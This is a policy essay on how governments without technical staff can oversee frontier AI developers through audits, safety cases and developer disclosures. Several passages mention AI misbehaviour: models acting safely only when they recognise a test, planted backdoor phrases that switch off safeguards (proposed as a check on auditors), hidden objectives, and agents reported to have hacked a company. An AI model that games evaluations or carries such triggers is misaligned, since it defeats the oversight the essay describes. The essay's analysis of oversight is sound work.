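| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and reads a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
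| 2. Moderate | Months. Adds partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years. Adds full access to every model, the training data and internal messages about safety | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
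| 4. Very high | Continuous. Adds tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends limited assurance for frontier AI in general and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the two higher levels as not yet feasible and includes a guess that they might become feasible during 2027 if investment starts soon.

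At both of the recommended levels, the auditor assumes that the developer isn't actively deceiving it. An auditor giving limited assurance takes most of the company's statements at face value. For moderate assurance, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal tests, which can reveal carelessness or selective reporting of the most flattering results. But an overseer who suspects fraud needs an audit that nobody could perform when the proposal was published.

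The levels are useful to an official with no technical training because they show which conclusions an audit cannot support. If a developer cites a limited-assurance audit as proof that it has no secret models, the official can reject the argument without reading the test results. Under the proposal, findings would also lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. An official could enforce much of this by checking whether the model on sale is the version the auditor examined.

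Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. The proposal describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

### Credit ratings before 2008

An auditor with skill and access is little help to a regulator if it has a reason to keep quiet. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate them. The policy researcher Keller Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the rating lost business immediately, while the penalty for an inflated rating came years later and was never large enough to threaten the agency's survival. The agencies had government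 certification throughout this period.

There is some evidence that the agencies knew better than their ratings implied. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies. The first found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-minded team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both suggest that the agencies' incentives were a bigger problem than their skill.

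A developer that consults several auditors and publishes only the best result is in effect retaking a test until it passes, which distorts the results even if every auditor is honest. An overseer can stop this without technical expertise by requiring developers to declare each audit before it starts and disclose every result.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required clients to pay upfront. A client could no longer withhold the fee if it disliked the rating, but it could still take its next security to another agency.

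### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable, even though audit teams needed fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reporting. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so probably many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

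Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment that covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checkers never competed for the audits they checked.
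- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the back-checks earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile if pollution followed a bell curve. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

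Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. An overseer of AI developers may therefore not need to identify honest auditors in advance, because a firm's honesty can depend on who hires it and who checks its work.

The trial tested the four changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also explain why the changes probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor to be lenient. Without the lottery, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. A randomly chosen auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work will still skimp on it. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

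### Copying the trial for AI

A government with no technical staff could assign auditors to developers by lottery, as long as there were enough competent auditors to draw from. If there were only two, a developer could build favorable relationships with both.

It could also collect a levy from developers and pay the auditors itself. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists favours pooled payment, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. At $1 million each, yearly moderate-assurance audits of six developers would cost $6 million, which is more than half of CAISSI's annual budget but a trivial sum for the companies. Setting the fee requires some knowledge of what an audit costs, which is also useful because a price well below cost is a warning sign that anyone can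 recognise, as it was in Gujarat.

Back-checks would be much harder to copy for AI audits. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same kind of instrument. To repeat an AI audit, a checker would need the exact version of the model, the same harness and settings, and enough computing power to run the tests again. The developer would have to keep all of this available for every audit, because it would not know which ones the checker would repeat.

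The checker would also need a rule for how much disagreement to tolerate. A model that succeeds at half its attempts will usually score from 6 to 14 in a run of 20, so an auditor who reports 7 and a checker who gets 13 may both be honest.

These tasks require experts, but fewer than a full testing programme would. If private firms audited 20 models a year, a public institute could repeat a fifth of the audits by examining only four. The remaining deterrence would come from what an auditor stands to lose. Suppose a false report wins an auditor $500,000 in future business, and a repeat audit exposes nine false reports in ten. If a fifth of audits are repeated, a dishonest auditor has an 18 per cent chance of exposure, so it must stand to lose at least $2.8 million to be deterred. Its licence to audit would have to be worth that much, which is a reason to pay auditors well.

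Even a perfect back-check shows only that somebody else gets the same result. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the auditor and the checker will agree and both be wrong. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman that could help, in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports the change.

For AI, specialists could build a model with a hidden flaw, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, and send it to auditors as if it were an ordinary product. The official would only have to count how many flaws each auditor found. If careless auditors find 30 per cent of planted flaws and good ones find 80 per cent, a rule that auditors must find at least four out of five would pass 3 per cent of the careless ones. It would also fail about a quarter of the good ones, so the official should test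 an auditor on more than five flaws before taking away its licence. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a permanent "auditor of auditors", like the non-profit body that has supervised American company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have to supervise this body, but that would mean overseeing one organisation instead of dozens of audits.

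### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in 2019 that governments delegate even more. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete for the companies' business and may have the power to fine them. Clark and Hadfield hoped competition would produce better methods of detecting unsafe models than a government agency could devise.

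Fathom, a non-profit, has drafted model legislation for a milder version that is voluntary for developers, with licensed bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs). In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good tests, while companies have no democratic authority to decide which risks the public should bear. They therefore want the government to choose the outcomes and IVOs to design and run the tests. Developers would join partly for legal protection. Under a bill in Ohio, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise.

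Whether private regulators would do their job depends on how the government pays them. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a private regulator that can be thorough or superficial. Being thorough costs the regulator 1 unit more per company. A thorough regulator detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a superficial one never does. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how careful to be.

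The model compares two ways of paying the regulator. A "bounty" rewards it only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays it by default, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's profit per company is as follows:

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, superficial | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, superficial |
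|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safely only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

A bounty for catching companies that take risks fails because a thorough regulator deters them and then has nobody left to catch. The regulator loses money, so it stops being thorough and the companies start taking risks again. In simulations where regulators and companies imitate their more successful peers, Bova and colleagues find that bounties leave companies behaving as if there were no regulators.

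The vigilant payment rewards deterrence itself. If companies behave safely only when watched, being thorough pays better as long as the payment exceeds

1 / (1 − *p*²),

where *p* is a superficial regulator's chance of detecting an unsafe company. The payment must be above 1 when *p* is zero and above 1.33 when *p* is one half. In the simulations, many regulators then become thorough, though not all.

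The other rows of the table show why. If companies always behave safely, superficial regulators earn more than thorough ones, so regulators become less thorough and companies can become reckless again. If companies are already reckless, being thorough isn't worthwhile for a regulator unless the payment exceeds about 2.8 units, because even a thorough regulator misses so much that it often has to give the money back. In the model, a larger payment also leads regulators to slow down projects whose risks were worth taking.

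The harder condition for a government without expertise is that it must discover what the private regulator missed. It can do so when an AI agent attacks a real company weeks after an auditor approved the developer's controls, but probably not when a model has a hidden objective or a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs the government to monitor the industry closely. Their model matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the danger that a company will shop for a lenient one.

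### Objections to licensed verifiers

That omission worries Scholl most. He expects IVOs to enforce the minimum the government requires while competing on speed and price, as the rating agencies did. Customers may not object, since some would expect a lightly checked model to have more useful features, and much of the harm from a failure would fall on others. Penalties for bad auditors have often been small. Scholl notes that the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. He considers assigning verifiers at random but objects that this would destroy the competition meant to improve their methods.

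*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers article republished by the Institute for Law and AI, similarly argues that developers would usually select and pay the bodies that certify them, which gives those bodies a reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers could lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

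Parts of Hadfield and Freedman's case are relevant to both critics, though they name neither. Under their proposal, the government could withdraw an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, misled the government about its plan or let its methods become obsolete. They also argue that insurers can't price AI risks until the law makes clear who is liable for what.

The point about insurance is good, but it supports settling the law first, not letting developers choose their verifiers. The threat to withdraw a licence is less convincing. Officials have to notice that an IVO has become lenient before they can act, and government certification didn't stop the rating agencies from misjudging the loans. Hadfield and Freedman's version would need back-checks or planted flaws to make the threat credible.

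The Gujarat trial also suggests a way to resolve Scholl's dilemma about random assignment. Auditors there could not compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. An AI overseer could assign auditors by lottery and give the more accurate ones higher fees or a better chance of selection in the next lottery. Auditors would then have a reason to invest in better methods without having to please the companies.

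### State laws and the White House Accord

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The Act requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to hire an auditor starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Act also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

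Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move away from trusting developers' own reports. The Act does make that move, but only to a limited extent. According to the law firm Akerman, the auditor determines whether a developer follows its own published safety protocols. A company that promises one cyber test a year and runs it would pass, while a company that promises twelve and runs eleven would not. Such an audit suits an overseer with little expertise, because an auditor can check compliance from company records. But it doesn't establish that the protocols are adequate, and it may tempt developers to promise less.

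California lets developers decide whether to use an IVO. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An earlier version of the bill would have shielded verified developers from some lawsuits.

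SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This is similar to the upfront payment that rating agencies accepted in 2008 and has the same weakness, because an IVO will still want the client to hire it again. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but the bill doesn't require it to publish what it found about any model.

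A companion law, AB 1405, orders the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, auditors must register before conducting any audit the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

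AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot, and that certification would help companies in court but not fully protect them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal officials.

The federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to install internal controls, create a team to check those controls, hire an independent external auditor and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary and its signatories will meet regularly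 to set standards themselves.

CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January. Auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

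| Arrangement | Must the company undergo an audit? | Who hires and pays the auditor? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Yes | A lottery assigns the auditor and a central pool pays | The regulator and the plant |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | The law has rules on reporting and publication |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | The law doesn't require publication |
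| White House Accord | By voluntary promise | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |

None of the three American arrangements assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common pool. They rely mainly on conflict-of-interest rules, which Gujarat also had before the trial.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most organisations that could audit developers depend on them for access, and some also depend on them for contracts. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators urged developers to give evaluators full control over what they publish and to admit several groups at once, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. If one group softened its findings,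 another could then contradict it.

Anthropic committed in September to let some evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow. An embedded evaluator can see a risky decision in time to object, and can notice when the company's practice differs from its documents. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend, in November 2026, whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems and set standards for an adequate audit.

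Working inside a company also makes it harder to stay independent. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The trial in Gujarat suggests that better incentives can overcome much of this problem, but its auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who works beside the same colleagues for two years may need stronger protection, such as a fixed term and a salary that the developer doesn't pay.

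Evaluators also depend on the company's own staff, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let METR examine internal records of the attack. In early October, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. Two of them had worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

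Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and had implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the three warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

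OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was still finalising their contracts, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

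Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, and an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator. Whichever account is right, auditors may learn less, because even limited assurance involves interviews with key staff, who will say less if they aren't sure what they're allowed to disclose.

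An overseer could reduce this uncertainty without deciding who was right. It could require every audit contract to state which employees may talk to the auditor and what they may share, and to name an arbiter outside the company for disputes. If a developer then dismissed an employee over contact with an auditor, it would have to show the outside arbiter which written rule the employee had broken.

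## Relying on the developer's own evidence, and the reports that can contradict it

Auditors and public testers usually examine a developer for a few weeks or months at a time. For the rest of the year, most of what an overseer knows comes from the developer. California, New York and the European Union have accepted this and built much of their regulation of frontier AI around documents that developers write.

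### Letting the company write the safety plan

A government can regulate a dangerous activity by prescribing methods, setting required results or requiring the company to manage the risk. A rule about methods might require an AI developer to run a particular jailbreak test before every release. Officials would have to know which test works and rewrite the rule whenever newer models made it obsolete. A rule about results might require that a model comply with no more than one dangerous request in a million. To show a rate that low, officials would need about 3 million trials in which the model never complies.

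Management-based regulation requires less of officials. The company writes a plan setting out where harm could arise and what to do about it. Officials check that the company has a plan, has given reasons for it and follows it. Food regulators oversee meat and seafood plants this way. Each plant identifies the points where contamination could enter, sets a limit for each (such as a minimum cooking temperature) and keeps records for inspectors.

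Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that the approach suits industries where firms differ greatly and the government can't easily measure results. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Some evidence suggests that planning rules can change behaviour. In the 1990s, several US states required industrial plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Lori Bennear found in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) that plants in those states cut their toxic releases more than plants elsewhere, though the effect faded after about six years. One explanation is that planning showed managers cheap savings they had overlooked. But an AI developer has less to gain from finding dangerous behaviour in its own model, because the discovery may delay a launch.

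An official with no technical training can confirm that a safety plan exists, and an ordinary auditor can often tell from company records whether staff followed it. Judging whether the plan is good enough takes expertise that officials lack. One response is to make the company argue in writing that its system is safe, so that others can challenge the argument.

### A safety case for one claim

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. Readers of a safety case should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer therefore has to explain why its test results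 make the harm unlikely, not just list the tests it ran.

A hypothetical developer wants to sell Model M online. Its top claim is that, until 30 June, the service won't enable people without hacking skills to break into hospital networks. It argues that such people would need the model to do the skilled work, which the model can't do. Its evidence is a trial in which 40 volunteers with no security training each spent three days trying to steal a marked file from a simulated hospital network. The developer switched off the model's filters, and nobody got the file.

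| Step in the argument | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The model in the trial is the model on sale | An ordinary auditor, by comparing the version records |
| 40 untrained volunteers took part and none got the file | A non-expert, from the recruitment records and the logs |
| The simulated network resembles those of real hospitals | A hospital security specialist, who need not understand AI |
| The volunteers got as much out of the model as real attackers would | An AI expert |
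| The model did not hold back because it recognised a test | An AI expert, and perhaps nobody with much confidence |
| New tools will not make the model much more capable before 30 June | An AI expert, although anyone can enforce the expiry date |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Officials, once a statistician has told them how large it could be |

If none of 40 volunteers succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. At that rate, about 70 of every 1,000 unskilled people who tried to attack hospitals would succeed. An official could reject the safety case for that reason alone, without knowing anything about AI.

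Officials may be reassured by checking the steps they understand. They could confirm every detail of the recruitment records and still approve a dangerous model, because the safety case fails if the model recognised the test. Buhl and colleagues report that critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They also acknowledge that they found little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

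In an example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, a developer must show that its system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No feasible number of tests could establish this directly, so the developer argues instead that the model lacks the necessary abilities. The argument leaves a margin for improvements after release, including a year of advances in the surrounding software and a limited amount of further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. An auditor could use records of computing use to check whether the developer stayed within the training limit.

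### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't prescribe what a good framework contains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage such risks.

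A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a reason, within 30 days, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of third parties, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It can redact trade secrets, but must explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

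The California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and normally due every three months. They give the state a first view of models that the public never sees, but cover only the risks that the developer chose to assess.

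New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Its main advantage is a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. California dropped a similar power for its attorney general from the final bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Large developers in New York must also file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and share the cost of administering these filings (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The filings give the regulator an initial list of the companies it oversees.

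The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and send the EU AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must justify the decision to go ahead and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is closer to a safety case than anything in SB 53. Signatories are also expected to have outside evaluators assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

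| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Compulsory since January 2026 | Compulsory from January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet compulsory duties |
| What the developer writes about each model | A public transparency report | A public transparency report | A report to the AI Office arguing that the risks are acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery, or sooner if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
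| Who receives the incident report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### The case for "trust but verify"

In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend California's approach as an answer to what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

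AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good reason not to write today's tests into law, but a weaker one for leaving the quality of the evidence to the companies.

So far, California's law relies more on trust than on verification. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly third-party audits from 2030 (California State Assembly), but the final law does not, and it gives no public body a right to test a model. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents. Their project also shows how small the pool of experts is. One author has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

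Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if an agency can identify what matters and verify it. Their three tests of a useful disclosure are whether the recipient can understand it, act on it and check it. An overseer can understand a statement that a developer "assessed cyber risk and found it low", but cannot act on it or check it. A statement that the developer will withdraw a model if an outside team breaks its safeguards within ten hours could pass all three tests, provided the overseer is told what the team found.

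Evidence from finance supports an emphasis on enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which new accounting disclosures brought benefits mainly in places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. Another study they cite found that hedge fund disclosures helped even without enforcement by regulators, but the customers were sophisticated investors. Most people affected by a frontier model lack the skill to interpret a risk report and have no practical way to avoid the model.

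### When companies own the yardstick

A company that writes its own safety plan can also change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its models reached certain capabilities before specified safeguards were in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic had reasons for this. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

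Karnofsky's point is consistent with the theory of cheap talk. The more a company loses by admitting that a model is dangerous, the less an overseer can learn from its denials. Removing the automatic pause may therefore make Anthropic's risk assessments more candid. But the public has lost a promise about what Anthropic will do, and more candid assessments protect people only if somebody can act on them.

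Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight. Her more serious complaint is about the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed scaling policy remains voluntary. If she is right, an auditor's truthful report that Anthropic had followed its legal framework would mean very little.

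xAI set itself a limit that anybody could check. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

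An official can see without any expertise that 71.9 is more than 50, but deciding whether a coding model should be exempt is harder, and xAI made that decision itself. Similar disputes arose over Google and OpenAI models. Google said its existing safety evaluations covered an upgraded version of its Deep Think system, although the upgrade scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark and Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on, had scored 31.1 per cent. Google also said it had carried out further evaluations and found the system safe. OpenAI said ambiguous wording explained why it had not applied certain safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

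An overseer could prevent some of these arguments by requiring each developer to list the models its limits cover before it has any scores, and to apply a weaker limit only to models whose training starts after the change. These rules would make a commitment harder to escape, but a developer that expected to be held to its limits might set very lenient ones. Gallagher therefore favours having someone other than the companies set the standards, as in American accounting, where an expert non-profit board writes them under a federal regulator's supervision.

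### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows that delegation can fail even when the overseer has expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies every new airliner design, but it can authorise the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this, supervised by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. Certifying the 737 MAX involved 91 plans for showing that parts of the aircraft met the rules. The FAA had delegated 79 of them to Boeing's unit by November 2016, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

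The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to about 0.6 degrees, but in 2016 the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system. The inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

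In those assessments, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. The House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

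The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that an uncorrected fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

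Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because American airlines had an exceptionally safe decade under the same system. The FAA's engineers could probably have recognised the danger if they had known how much MCAS had changed and how long the test pilot had taken to respond. An AI regulator with fewer experts would need to be stricter about obtaining such facts. It could require a developer to list every change made after the safety assessment, have the original assessors sign it again, and provide the measurement behind each important assumption. Even someone who knew nothing about aircraft could see that the pilot's ten seconds was longer than the assumed four, but only if the manufacturer disclosed the figure.

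### Banks' internal risk models

Banking offers better statistical evidence of how firms behave when a regulator relies on their own numbers. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less. The international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate part of their capital requirement with their own risk models once supervisors had approved the models. If a bank's model estimated a lower chance that a borrower would default, the bank could hold less capital against the loan.

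Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the change in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). German banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules at once. Comparing loans within each bank reduced the risk of mistaking a difference between good and bad banks for an effect of the rules.

The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so five to ten more loans in every 1,000 defaulted than the models had led the regulator to expect. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier.

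Plosser and Santos reached a similar conclusion about American banks in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. They studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower and each estimates the chance of default. Honest estimates for the same borrower should differ only by chance or method. But banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, systematically reported less risk. The gap was as large as 1 percentage point across a whole portfolio.

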